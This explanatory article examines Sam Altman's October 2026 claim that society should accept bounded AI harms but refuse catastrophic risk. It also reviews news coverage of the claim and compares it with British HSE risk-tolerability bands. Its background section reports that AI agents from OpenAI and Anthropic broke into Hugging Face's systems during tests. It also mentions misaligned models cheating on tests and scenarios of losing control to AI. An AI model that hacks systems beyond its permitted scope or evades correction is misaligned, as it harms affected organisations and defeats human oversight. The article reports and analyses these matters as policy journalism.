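# Altman's line between tolerable AI harms and unacceptable catastrophic risk, October 2026

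## Background: OpenAI, Anthropic and the summer of 2026

Sam Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. In an interview published by the US political news outlet Politico on 4 October 2026, he said the world should tolerate some harms from artificial intelligence (AI), such as hacks and scams, in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it, but should not tolerate catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control over AI.

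The remark came at the end of three months in which OpenAI and its closest rival, Anthropic, both disclosed break-ins by their own AI models. During that time, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down, and both companies signed a safety accord at the White House.

### The two companies

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021. According to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic has for years presented itself as more careful about safety than its main competitors. It makes the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, began as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases and moved into AI in 2014. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026)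 recalls wondering in those years whether to work in the field at all. He concluded, in part, that the size of the danger depends on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, so how companies build it matters as much as whether they do.

Altman told the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, "We are the pragmatic centrists" on stage at a G20 technology meeting in early September, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*. He said OpenAI wanted to avoid both blind optimism and "doomerism", a dismissive word for the expectation that advanced AI will end in disaster.

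Both men have a financial interest in what they say about risk. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) noted that both companies are preparing for stock-market debuts that could value them at many hundreds of billions of dollars. Sceptics have argued for years that the industry warns about its products to make them seem all-powerful. But a chief executive preparing for a listing also has a reason to call the product's everyday harms tolerable, so commercial motive alone is not enough to decide which of the two to believe.

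### Five terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. As the technology advances, a model usually loses that status within a year.

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, for example by running code or using websites. A plain chatbot returns text and waits for the next message, while an agent with a goal can write a program, run it, read the error message and try something else. Developers can also set many agents to work on one task. Because an agent can take these extra steps, it can break into a computer without a person typing the commands.

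*Misuse* is harm done by a person using AI as a tool, such as a scam or a hack. It ranges from petty to very serious. On 10 September, Anthropic said it had blocked people trying to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons.

*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system might, for example, cheat on a test its developers meant it to solve honestly.

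*Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. If developers notice that a model is misaligned and switch it off, the misalignment is a product fault, perhaps a serious one. Altman classed a misaligned model that they cannot switch off as an unacceptable risk.

Misuse and loss of control also call for different defences. In his November essay Amodei writes that whether people can use a model for cyberattacks or bioweapons depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Keeping control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they are willing, or legally obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

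### July to early September: intrusions and a resignation

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident." Anthropic made a similar announcement about its own models, and the two announcements came about a week apart. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring.

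By early September, Altman had told Axios he suspected that "from here on" OpenAI's pace would depend on how quickly it could make progress on alignment and safety. He attributed his caution to the general speed of AI progress, with models becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities, rather than to the Hugging Face break-in alone.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, and self-improving means it would help build its own successors. The posts reached more than 100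 million people overnight.

The slogan spread more widely than the argument behind it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure around it, though not fake. He said researchers at the companies see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also held that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. This objection applies directly to Altman's line, since someone has to decide which harms are acceptable.

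Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct, which made the warning harder to dismiss. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The percentage is one person's estimate, and nobody can check it. His statement about the missing plan is better evidence, because he leads that work.

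Three days after Coxon's post, on Friday 11 September, another former Anthropic employee, Joe Benton, published his reasons for leaving a safety team. Benton wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped because if they stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

Altman gave an interview to Fortune magazine the same day. According to *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), he said that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development. He called OpenAI's stock-market listing "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and said it would not happen before 2027. He also alluded to a pact with industry peers to slow down while safety work caught up.

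### What Amodei asked for

Amodei was the first to speak publicly. On Saturday 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Pacing, as he uses the term, means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training or technical progress.

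Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. One was recursive self-improvement, the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He said it had sped up progress drastically since roughly the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried about the same behaviour in stronger agents. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast matters for any line between tolerable and catastrophic harm because it implies that a minor incident can be a small-scale example of a catastrophic one.

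Amodei also argued in the essay that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, and would give the public time to deliberate. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought the idea made little sense, because he accepted the old objection that researchers would have little use for the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them for alignment risks would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thought extra time had become more useful because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine.

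His plan has three parts, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company at the frontier gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of the training process as well as of finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this part at once.
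- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law stands in the way of some such agreements, so this part needs government help, possibly in the form of antitrust waivers.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach terms with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

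Altman responded on X the same day, saying that OpenAI would commit to embedded evaluators and would "have more to share soon", ABC News reported. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right." News outlets described Altman as backing the call to slow down. That description is fair but incomplete, because his firm promise was to admit evaluators, which a company can do without slowing down. The parts of the plan that would limit speed depended on rivals and governments.

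### What the companies signed

On Tuesday 29 September, President Donald Trump met the heads of the large AI companies in Washington and published a one-page document, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. Amodei signed for Anthropic. Its president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, while Altman gave the keynote at the company's developer conference in San Francisco that day.

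Singh (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, lists four layers of control that the document asks of each company:

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- an internal team that makes sure those controls, and the monitoring and detection, work as intended;
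- an external auditor or evaluator who independently assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of both internal and external auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The wording about unintended hacking shows how much the summer's incidents had shaped the text. The external auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluator but has the narrower job of checking whether a company's controls work as the company intends. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance or specifies a level of risk at which it must stop.

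The accord is entirely voluntary. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, called the text a statement of principles and of voluntary commitments, while Trump called it "morally binding". Trump had a commercial sanction in mind. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." The signatories wrote that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into laws or regulations, but Trump had promised earlier the same day that the government would not limit the development of AI.

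Outside opinion on the accord was divided. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously promised to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much, citing the hacking incidents and arguing that the consequences of such events grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

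Altman halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. On the day of the signing, he used Amodei's word, "pacing", when he told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model."

### The interview

Five days later Politico published Brendan Bordelon's interview with Altman. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that it appeared in the first edition of Decoded, a daily technology newsletter and podcast due to launch on Monday 5 October. Congress had still not passed a law on AI. The two companies had by now signed the same accord and their chief executives had endorsed the same inspectors, but they still disagreed about what the law should require. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* that Altman drew the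 line between tolerable and catastrophic harm when asked where OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's.

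## What Altman said, and how it was reported

Altman drew the line between tolerable and unacceptable harm over several answers in the Politico interview. Other outlets quoted parts of those answers, sometimes in translation. Their versions mostly agree on his words but differ in how much they quote. A reader who saw only the first half of the line could think Altman was defending harms that he rejected.

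### The gap with Anthropic

Brendan Bordelon asked Altman how he differed from Anthropic, but reporters describe the question differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez says it was about new AI rules. Sunil (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’*, says it was about Altman's worldview, and TechSpot, in *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026), says it was about the companies' approaches to AI safety. Altman's answer concerns what the law should permit if the question was about rules, but it could cover almost anything an AI company does if the question was about his worldview. He went on to talk about regulation, which better fits a question about rules.

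Altman began, "I think there's a lot of daylight," meaning a clear gap between his position and Amodei's. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* that Altman agreed with Amodei that AI needs regulation but differed on how heavy-handed the rules should be.

TechSpot has the fullest version of the sentence that made the headlines. Altman said "one of the differences" between OpenAI and "some of the stricter AI safety people" is that OpenAI believes "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for "the benefits of this technology and people having the agency". Agency here means people's power to act and decide for themselves by using AI.

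Most other reports start the quotation at "We believe" and so leave out the group he was contrasting OpenAI with. Their readers will assume he meant Anthropic. That is a reasonable guess given the question, but nothing in the sentence shows that Anthropic wants a world without any bad things. According to Stanciuc, an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models.

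OpenAI's "lighter touch regulatory stance", Altman then said, "comes with an accepting of the fact" that some bad things will happen "as society figures out the resilience". (*AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) prints "an acceptance of the fact", which means the same.) Resilience is society's ability to withstand harms caused with or by AI, repair the damage and learn from it.

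This sentence narrows the first one in two ways. The bad things Altman had in mind include those that a stricter law might prevent but a lighter one would allow. He also expected them to happen during a period of learning, which suggests they would be temporary. He gave no end date for that period, and in the quotation he does not address the possibility that harms grow faster than society's ability to absorb them.

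It also mixes a forecast with a judgement. Almost everyone can agree that some bad things "are going to happen" with a technology that more than a billion people use. The claim that the world "should accept" them is separate and needs an argument. Altman argued for it by describing two trades he would refuse.

### Two refused trades

Altman said he "wouldn't take a trade" that ensured "no major hacks", no misuse, "zero scams" and "zero all the other bad things that will happen". His reason was that people "will do tremendously, orders of magnitude, more good stuff than bad stuff". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the plural implies at least a hundred times as much good as bad.

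This wording comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez, who links to the podcast recording and keeps Altman's "like" and "kind of". Sunil, Wheatley and Forster link to Politico's written article and print smoother versions. Sunil, for example, drops the second "zero" and prints "zero scams or all the other bad things". The differences don't change what Altman was refusing.

The quoted sentence describes what the world would gain from the trade, but what it would give up appears only in the reporters' paraphrases. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the alternative Altman had in mind was to restrict access to AI severely. Kanchwala, in *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'*, also describes the sacrifice as restricting the technology. The refusal would make little sense without that sacrifice, since nobody would otherwise turn down a world without scams.

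Altman rejected one extreme trade, in which people would give up most of their access to AI in return for complete safety from misuse. Many less restrictive measures would reduce harm without eliminating it. A company might, for instance, check the identity of customers who want its strongest hacking tools, which would inconvenience a few people and stop some attacks. Altman's statement neither rules out such a measure nor commits him to it.

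According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman also said that preventing every bad use would be impossible. If so, nobody could offer the trade he turned down. The proposals under discussion are more modest. Amodei has suggested a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that oversees civil aviation. The new regulator could require tests and audits of AI models, and block or reverse the release of those that fall short on public safety. This would lower the risk without promising to remove it, so an argument against zero harm does not settle whether Amodei's regulator is a good idea.

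OpenAI has also supported some regulation. In August it backed a California law that requires AI companies to publish a safety framework and a plan for mitigating catastrophic risks, and to report any loss of control of a model. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that OpenAI asked for the law to cover the monitoring of models during development as well. But these duties mostly concern catastrophic risks, so OpenAI's support for them is little evidence of how much Altman would do to prevent ordinary scams.

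The other trade-off was about who should have the technology. Altman said he understood, but disagreed with, people who think AI is so dangerous "that a single lab in San Francisco should have it", prevent anything bad from happening and "figure out how to dole out the benefits". Wheatley quotes him calling this a "completely unacceptable trade-off". Altman did not name the lab in the quoted remarks. Kanchwala links them to criticism of Anthropic by technology advisers close to Trump, who have argued that safety rules could entrench big, established companies.

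Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Altman as saying that shutting people out "also is a way that this can go horribly wrong", because they would lose the "control and agency over the future they should have". Altman thus counted concentrated power among the ways AI could end badly.

Altman made the same point a month later on another podcast, *Figuring Out With Raj Shamani*. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him naming two disasters: a loss of control to AI, and a world in which "one person or company or country gets way too powerful". His position therefore implies that too much caution is dangerous as well as too little, because whoever guards the AI could end up controlling the future.

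### Bounded, understood, catastrophic

Altman came closest to stating a rule when he recommended a middle course. "Accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand," he said, in exchange for the benefits, liberty and agency. "But don't accept, like, the really catastrophic risk." Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the whole passage, while Sunil, TechSpot, Forster and Stanciuc include only his rejection of catastrophic risk. As a result, far fewer readers saw his two conditions for accepting a risk than saw his remark about bad things, which those conditions limit.

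The reports word Altman's refusal differently. Sunil and TechSpot quote "the really catastrophic risks", in the plural, and Forster quotes "really catastrophic risk", without the article. The singular in Quiroz-Gutierrez's transcription could refer to one particular danger rather than the class of dangers that the plural describes. The other three reports all add "a serious loss of control to AI" as an example, but they link it to the refusal in their own words, so the quotations do not show exactly how Altman connected the two.

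Altman spoke of losing control *to* AI, which Kanchwala paraphrases as losing control *over* AI systems. The change affects the meaning, because losing control to a system suggests that it ends up in charge, while people could lose control over a system that then does little. In November, Altman described a world in which people "cede control of the future" to far more capable systems "and we can't get it back", which supports the stronger reading. If he meant the same thing in October, a "serious" loss of control is permanent, and neither quotation covers an escape that engineers end within days.

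That leaves two tests for accepting a risk and one ground for refusing it. Altman defined none of the three in the quoted passages. A *bounded risk* is most naturally one whose worst plausible outcome is limited and allows people to recover. A risk that "we understand" is presumably one where people know how the harm comes about and roughly how likely it is. He repeated the verb "accept" without an "and" or an "or", so a listener cannot tell whether a risk must pass both tests or only one. The choice changes the result:

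| Kind of risk | If it must pass both tests | If one test is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded and understood, such as a familiar email scam written with AI | Accept | Accept |
| Bounded but not understood, such as strange behaviour by a model on an isolated computer | No answer | Accept |
| Understood but very large, such as the release of a known pathogen | Refuse if catastrophic, otherwise no answer | Accept because people understand it, yet refuse if catastrophic |
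| Neither bounded nor understood, such as a new kind of AI attack spreading across the internet | Refuse if catastrophic, otherwise no answer | Refuse if catastrophic, otherwise no answer |

If passing one test is enough, the rule contradicts itself in the case of the pathogen. Scientists can understand very well how a disease spreads, but that does not make an outbreak small. People following the rule would then have to both accept the risk and refuse it. The contradiction disappears if refusal takes priority, or if a risk has to pass both tests. Requiring both tests is the more cautious reading and probably the fairer one, since Altman offered the rule as a middle ground.

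Even if a tolerable risk must be both bounded and understood, Altman did not say what to do about one that is bounded but that nobody understands. For example, a model on a computer with no network connection can do only limited damage, even if nobody knows why it behaves as it does. Once the model can reach the internet, however, its developers can hardly know how far the damage might go unless they understand what it is capable of, so the two tests become hard to separate.

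He also left out harms that are large but not catastrophic. Suppose a hack closed a country's hospitals for a week. Experts might understand the attack completely and the country would recover, but many patients could die in the meantime. Whether that harm counts as bounded depends on how much damage a society can take and still be said to have recovered. Altman gave no figure for this or for the point at which a risk becomes catastrophic.

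He also did not give a probability. A company that keeps building frontier models cannot honestly put the chance of catastrophe at zero, so "don't accept" must mean keeping that chance below some level. What the refusal requires in practice depends on that level. A company that stopped at one in a million would behave very differently from one that stopped at one in twenty, though both could use Altman's sentence.

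His examples fit the rule imperfectly. He listed hacks, scams and misuse as things to tolerate and loss of control as the thing to refuse, which sorts harms by cause, while the rule about bounded and catastrophic risk sorts them by size. The two often agree, but a terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon would be committing misuse and might cause a catastrophe. The rule would make that case unacceptable. When he described the trade he refused, he put no limit on the size of the "misuse", and the hacks he mentioned were "major" ones. The rule is the better guide to his view, because he stated it as a general principle and gave the list in passing.

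Altman's reason for tolerating harm is about what "people" will do with AI, so it applies to scams and hacks committed by human users, not to break-ins that AI agents carry out by themselves. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, nonetheless takes Altman to be arguing for giving the industry a pass while its models break into foreign governments and agencies. Altman's phrase "major hacks" is vague enough to invite that reading, but his reason does not support it.

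Acceptance is also conditional, because the world accepts these risks "in exchange for" something. A small, familiar harm that benefits no one would not qualify. Evidence can confirm or refute benefits such as new medicines, whereas Altman thinks people should have liberty and agency regardless of the results. He could therefore turn out to be wrong about the ratio of good uses to bad and still defend wide access on grounds of liberty and agency.

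### What the headlines kept

Twelve outlets, from Fortune to Russia's state news agency, ran headlines about Altman's willingness to accept harm, and none of the headlines mentioned his refusal of catastrophic risk. The articles below them varied more. Six of the English-language reports compare as follows:

| Report | What people must accept, in the headline | Opening | Refusal of catastrophic risk |
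|---|---|---|---|
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune | "some 'bad things' happening with AI" | First half only | In the summary for shared links and later in the article |
| Stanciuc, The Next Web | "some harm from AI" | First half only | Midway through the article |
| Wheatley, SiliconANGLE | "some bad things", for those who want AI | First half, with a remark that Altman takes security risks seriously | Fifth paragraph |
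| Forster, The Daily Beast | Nothing specific; a "Terrifying Proclamation" | A "chilling message" about trade-offs | After the quotations about accepting harm |
| TechSpot | Some "bad things" | First half, with the end of humanity among the bad things | Late in the article |
| Tangermann, Futurism | Suffering "for the Glories of AI" | First half only | Absent from the headline and opening |

Leaving Altman's refusal to accept a catastrophe out of a headline is defensible. No head of a large AI company argues for accepting one, so the refusal was unsurprising, and the news was that he would tolerate "some bad things". But an opening paragraph has more room, and readers need the refusal to understand how much "some bad things" covers.

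TechSpot made the most serious mistake of the six. Its opening lists "the potential end of humanity" among the bad things AI brings, then says Altman suggested that people accept them. This includes the clearest example of what he refused to accept among the harms he was willing to tolerate. The article does quote his refusal correctly, but only after a long list of complaints about job losses, data centres and copyright.

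Smaller changes had a similar effect. Altman said that the world "should" accept some bad things, which is a recommendation people can reject. Wheatley's headline uses "need to", and Fortune's uses "has to". Fortune also gave its article three headlines. The one above the text includes "some", but the versions for browser tabs and shared links omit it, so they put no limit on how many of AI's "bad things" the world must accept.

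Stanciuc's headline puts "should accept some harm from AI" in quotation marks, as if Altman had said it. The article itself quotes him as saying "some bad things happening", and so do the reports that quote him at greater length. Stanciuc told readers that The Next Web had not seen the full interview. Kanchwala's headline in India's Free Press Journal also presents a paraphrase as a quotation, but the three sentences beneath it include both Altman's acceptance of some risk and his rejection of a serious loss of control.

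Fox Business got a different point wrong. The summary of *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) describes Altman as "pushing back against Anthropic's call for slower AI development". Altman had endorsed that call on the day Amodei made it, and Wheatley reports that Altman repeated his agreement in the interview. He was pushing back against stricter regulation. Fox Business confused how fast companies should develop AI with how tightly the law should control it, and the interview showed "a lot of daylight" only on the second.

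In Sweden, translation removed still more. The headline of Malmén (2026), in *Altman*, means "We have to accept that bad things happen", without the "some" that appears in the article's first sentence. The brief article includes Altman's objection to a single lab but omits his remark that he understood the opposing view, which makes him sound more dismissive than he was. It does not mention catastrophic risk.

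The Russian version was the least accurate. In the headline above the text of *Глава OpenAI считает, что преимущества ИИ оправдывают риски* (2026), RIA Novosti reported Altman as claiming that the advantages of AI justify "all" the accompanying risks, and it repeated this in the first sentence. The quotation directly below contradicts that claim, because in it he accepts "some" bad things. RIA Novosti also translated "people having the agency" as a phrase meaning "for the sake of the people who will manage it". Altman was talking about the freedom of the general public, but a Russian reader could easily think he meant the technology's operators. RIA Novosti also left out his refusal to accept catastrophic risk.

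Public reaction centred on the first half of Altman's position, which was the half in the headlines. Sunil reports that the AI sceptic Gary Marcus and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, criticised the bargain, and that a second Fortune article described the remarks as a "tone shift". On 29 October, more than three weeks after the interview, Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026) still used only the first half in its headline. The headline attributed the quotation "Accept some bad things to get benefits of AI" to Altman, though the wording was not his.

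## Bounded risks, and whether they stay bounded

In the passage that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, Altman advised the world to "accept bounded risks" and gave hacks and scams as examples. Most hacks and scams are small, but their typical size is a poor guide to how much damage they could do. A scam that takes $1,000 from one bank customer does limited damage, but criminals who could use the same trick on every customer at once might bring the bank down.

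### What keeps a risk bounded

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, treats risk as a two-part idea. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* defines it as the likelihood that a hazard will do harm, together with a measure of that harm. A risk can outgrow its bounds in either part, by becoming more likely or by doing more damage. Four properties keep it in check:

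- The worst plausible loss has a limit.
- People can recover from it. A bank can refund stolen money, but nobody can reverse a death or make a published secret private again.
- The events are largely independent, so that one theft does not make thousands of others more likely.
- People can estimate the probability, usually because they have seen the same thing happen many times.

Two very different risks can have the same expected cost, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose 100 million people use online banking, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1,000 to a scam. That makes about a million thefts and $1 billion in losses a year. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a cyberattack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected cost of the cyberattack is also $1 billion a year.

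The two have little else in common. If the thefts are independent, the yearly total varies little, with a standard deviation of about $1 million, or 0.1 per cent of the average. An insurer could charge each customer $10 a year, plus overheads, and pay every claim. For the cyberattack, the same premium would raise $1 billion a year, so if the attack came in the tenth year, the insurer would hold $10 billion and owe $1 trillion.

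Banks can also learn from the thefts, because after a year they have a million cases to study. They can see which tricks work, show a new warning to half their customers and measure the difference. The trillion-dollar attack gives them nothing to study until it happens, and even a decade without one is weak evidence that it is unlikely. The chance of ten years without an attack is 99 per cent if the yearly risk is one in a thousand and 90 per cent if it is one in a hundred, so a quiet decade would hardly help anyone tell those two risks apart.

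Losses can easily stop being independent without anyone noticing. Suppose all 100 million customers rely on the same AI assistant to check their payments, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that thieves find a way to fool it for all of them at once. Each customer still has a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000, and the expected cost is still $1 billion a year. But the losses now arrive together, as a $100 billion theft about once a century.

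A much weaker link between the thefts is enough to cause trouble. If *n* people each lose an amount *L* with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the total is

*L* × √[*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)]

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's losses. For the bank customers, a correlation of zero gives the $1 million above. A correlation of just 0.01 gives about $1 billion, as much as the expected loss itself.

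Altman has described this kind of dependence. In October 2025 he said on a podcast run by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that strange effects could spread through whole societies once billions of people consult "the same brain" (Çıtak, 2025, *Sam Altman*).

Of the harms on Altman's list, ordinary scams are the most likely to stay bounded, because banks can often refund the victims and most frauds are unrelated. Major hacks are less likely to stay bounded, because thousands of organisations run the same software and a single flaw can expose them all. The list also includes "misuse", which is too broad a category to have a bound.

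Past figures may also mislead. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the regulator's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, warns that changes in technology can make past accidents a poor guide to future ones. Five years of data on email fraud would do little to help a bank in the first year that scammers could use AI agents to hold a thousand phone conversations at once. Altman's other condition, that people understand the risk, is hardest to meet just after a new ability appears.

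### Britain's three bands

Altman sorts risks into two groups, those to accept and those to refuse. HSE uses three bands, which it developed for nuclear power stations and then extended to other hazards. *Reducing risks, protecting people*, a web page HSE updated in July 2024, still presents the three bands as the approach its inspectors use.

HSE rules out unacceptable risks, at the top, whatever the benefits, unless someone can reduce them or there are exceptional reasons to continue. Broadly acceptable risks, at the bottom, are comparable to those people treat as trivial in daily life. Tolerable risks, in between, are those people put up with to secure a benefit such as jobs or electricity.

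The tolerable band comes with conditions. Someone has to assess the risk on the best available evidence, keep it as low as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically in case new knowledge or techniques allow a further reduction. For risks of death, HSE suggests these boundaries:

| Risk | Yearly boundary | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person, whether a worker or a member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable below this level |
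| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above it, except for unusual groups |
| Death of a member of the public, where others impose the risk in society's wider interest | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above it |
| An accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable above it |

The figures are guidelines, and HSE admits that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the annual death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, well below the limit for workers. A building firm that cited this figure would still have to show that it had taken every reasonable precaution. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues likewise treat a risk in the middle band as tolerable only if it is kept as low as reasonably practicable.

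HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains how that duty works at major chemical sites. (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable", and COMAH is the set of rules on major accident hazards.) The operator has to say what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it has not done it. If a measure looks reasonable on engineering grounds, the operator must adopt it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance, which HSE has since withdrawn, mentions a factor of ten as a possible upper value. Near the top of the tolerable band, an operator might have to spend up to ten times what the prevented harm is worth.

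Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI company $5 million a year and prevent $2 million of fraud. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. If the right factor were three, the company would have to spend up to three times the benefit, or $6 million, so it would have to adopt the safeguard. HSE's numbers concern deaths at industrial sites and don't establish the right factor for fraud, but its method puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk.

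Altman's remark contains no such duty. The world could "accept some bad things" whether or not the company responsible had taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI does take precautions, so the remark may simply be incomplete. But a regulator who relied on it would have no grounds for asking the company to do more about a small harm.

The duty matters even when the average risk is tiny, as it was with gas safety in Britain. Over five years in the 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas averaged 1 in 1,510,000, low enough for the bottom band. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped cheap checks on heating systems, because their tenants, often young people, were in more danger than average. AI scams could follow the same pattern. If they mainly harmed people with dementia, a low average loss across the population would not justify leaving out an inexpensive safeguard.

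HSE agrees with Altman that a technology can kill people and still leave society better off. Its example is electricity, which carries a yearly risk of death of around one in a million but saves many more lives through heating, lighting and life-support machines. But HSE still compares the cost of each further precaution with the harm it would prevent. Electricity's overall benefits don't excuse faulty wiring. Similarly, even if AI does far more good than harm overall, there may be particular scams that a company should have stopped.

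HSE also addresses risks that are bounded but poorly understood, which Altman's rule does not cover. It requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. Its analysts construct credible worst cases and plan for them. They do not treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, although they give some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing.

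Altman and HSE are closer on extreme risks. HSE believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk, however unlikely, and Altman's refusal of catastrophic risk is similar. HSE's limits also indicate how strict such a refusal might be. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade works out at about 1 per cent a year for each person, a hundred times HSE's limit for the public. To meet that limit, the chance over ten years would have to be below about 0.1 per cent.

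The limit for large accidents is even stricter. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, as the chemical guidance assumes, an accident that kills a million people is intolerable if its probability exceeds one in 100 million a year.

These sums illustrate scale and are not a standard for AI. HSE designed the rule on large accidents for industrial sites and doubts it would be valid even for a burst dam. The nuclear document, on the website of Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, also warns that the same limits do not suit every industry. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to one part in 100 million. Sunil reports that Altman called a 10 per cent risk of AI killing people by the end of the decade unacceptable. A company could agree with him and still run a risk far above what HSE would allow at a chemical plant.

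### Whether society learns fast enough

HSE makes a site's operator responsible for reducing its risks. Altman leaves more of that work to society, which he expects to suffer some harm while it "figures out the resilience".

Altman has held a version of this view for years. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), an essay for OpenAI, he argued that the company should release weaker systems early and learn from how people use them. This would reduce the number of situations in which OpenAI had only one chance to get things right, and give the public and governments time to adapt. He added that OpenAI would change its plans significantly if the dangers of release, such as helping malicious people, came to outweigh the benefits.

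By October 2025 he was defending the release of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, on the same grounds. According to Çıtak, he said that society and AI must "co-evolve", and that the world would soon have to deal with video models that could fake anyone. Early exposure would let people develop social norms and safeguards before the tools became more powerful.

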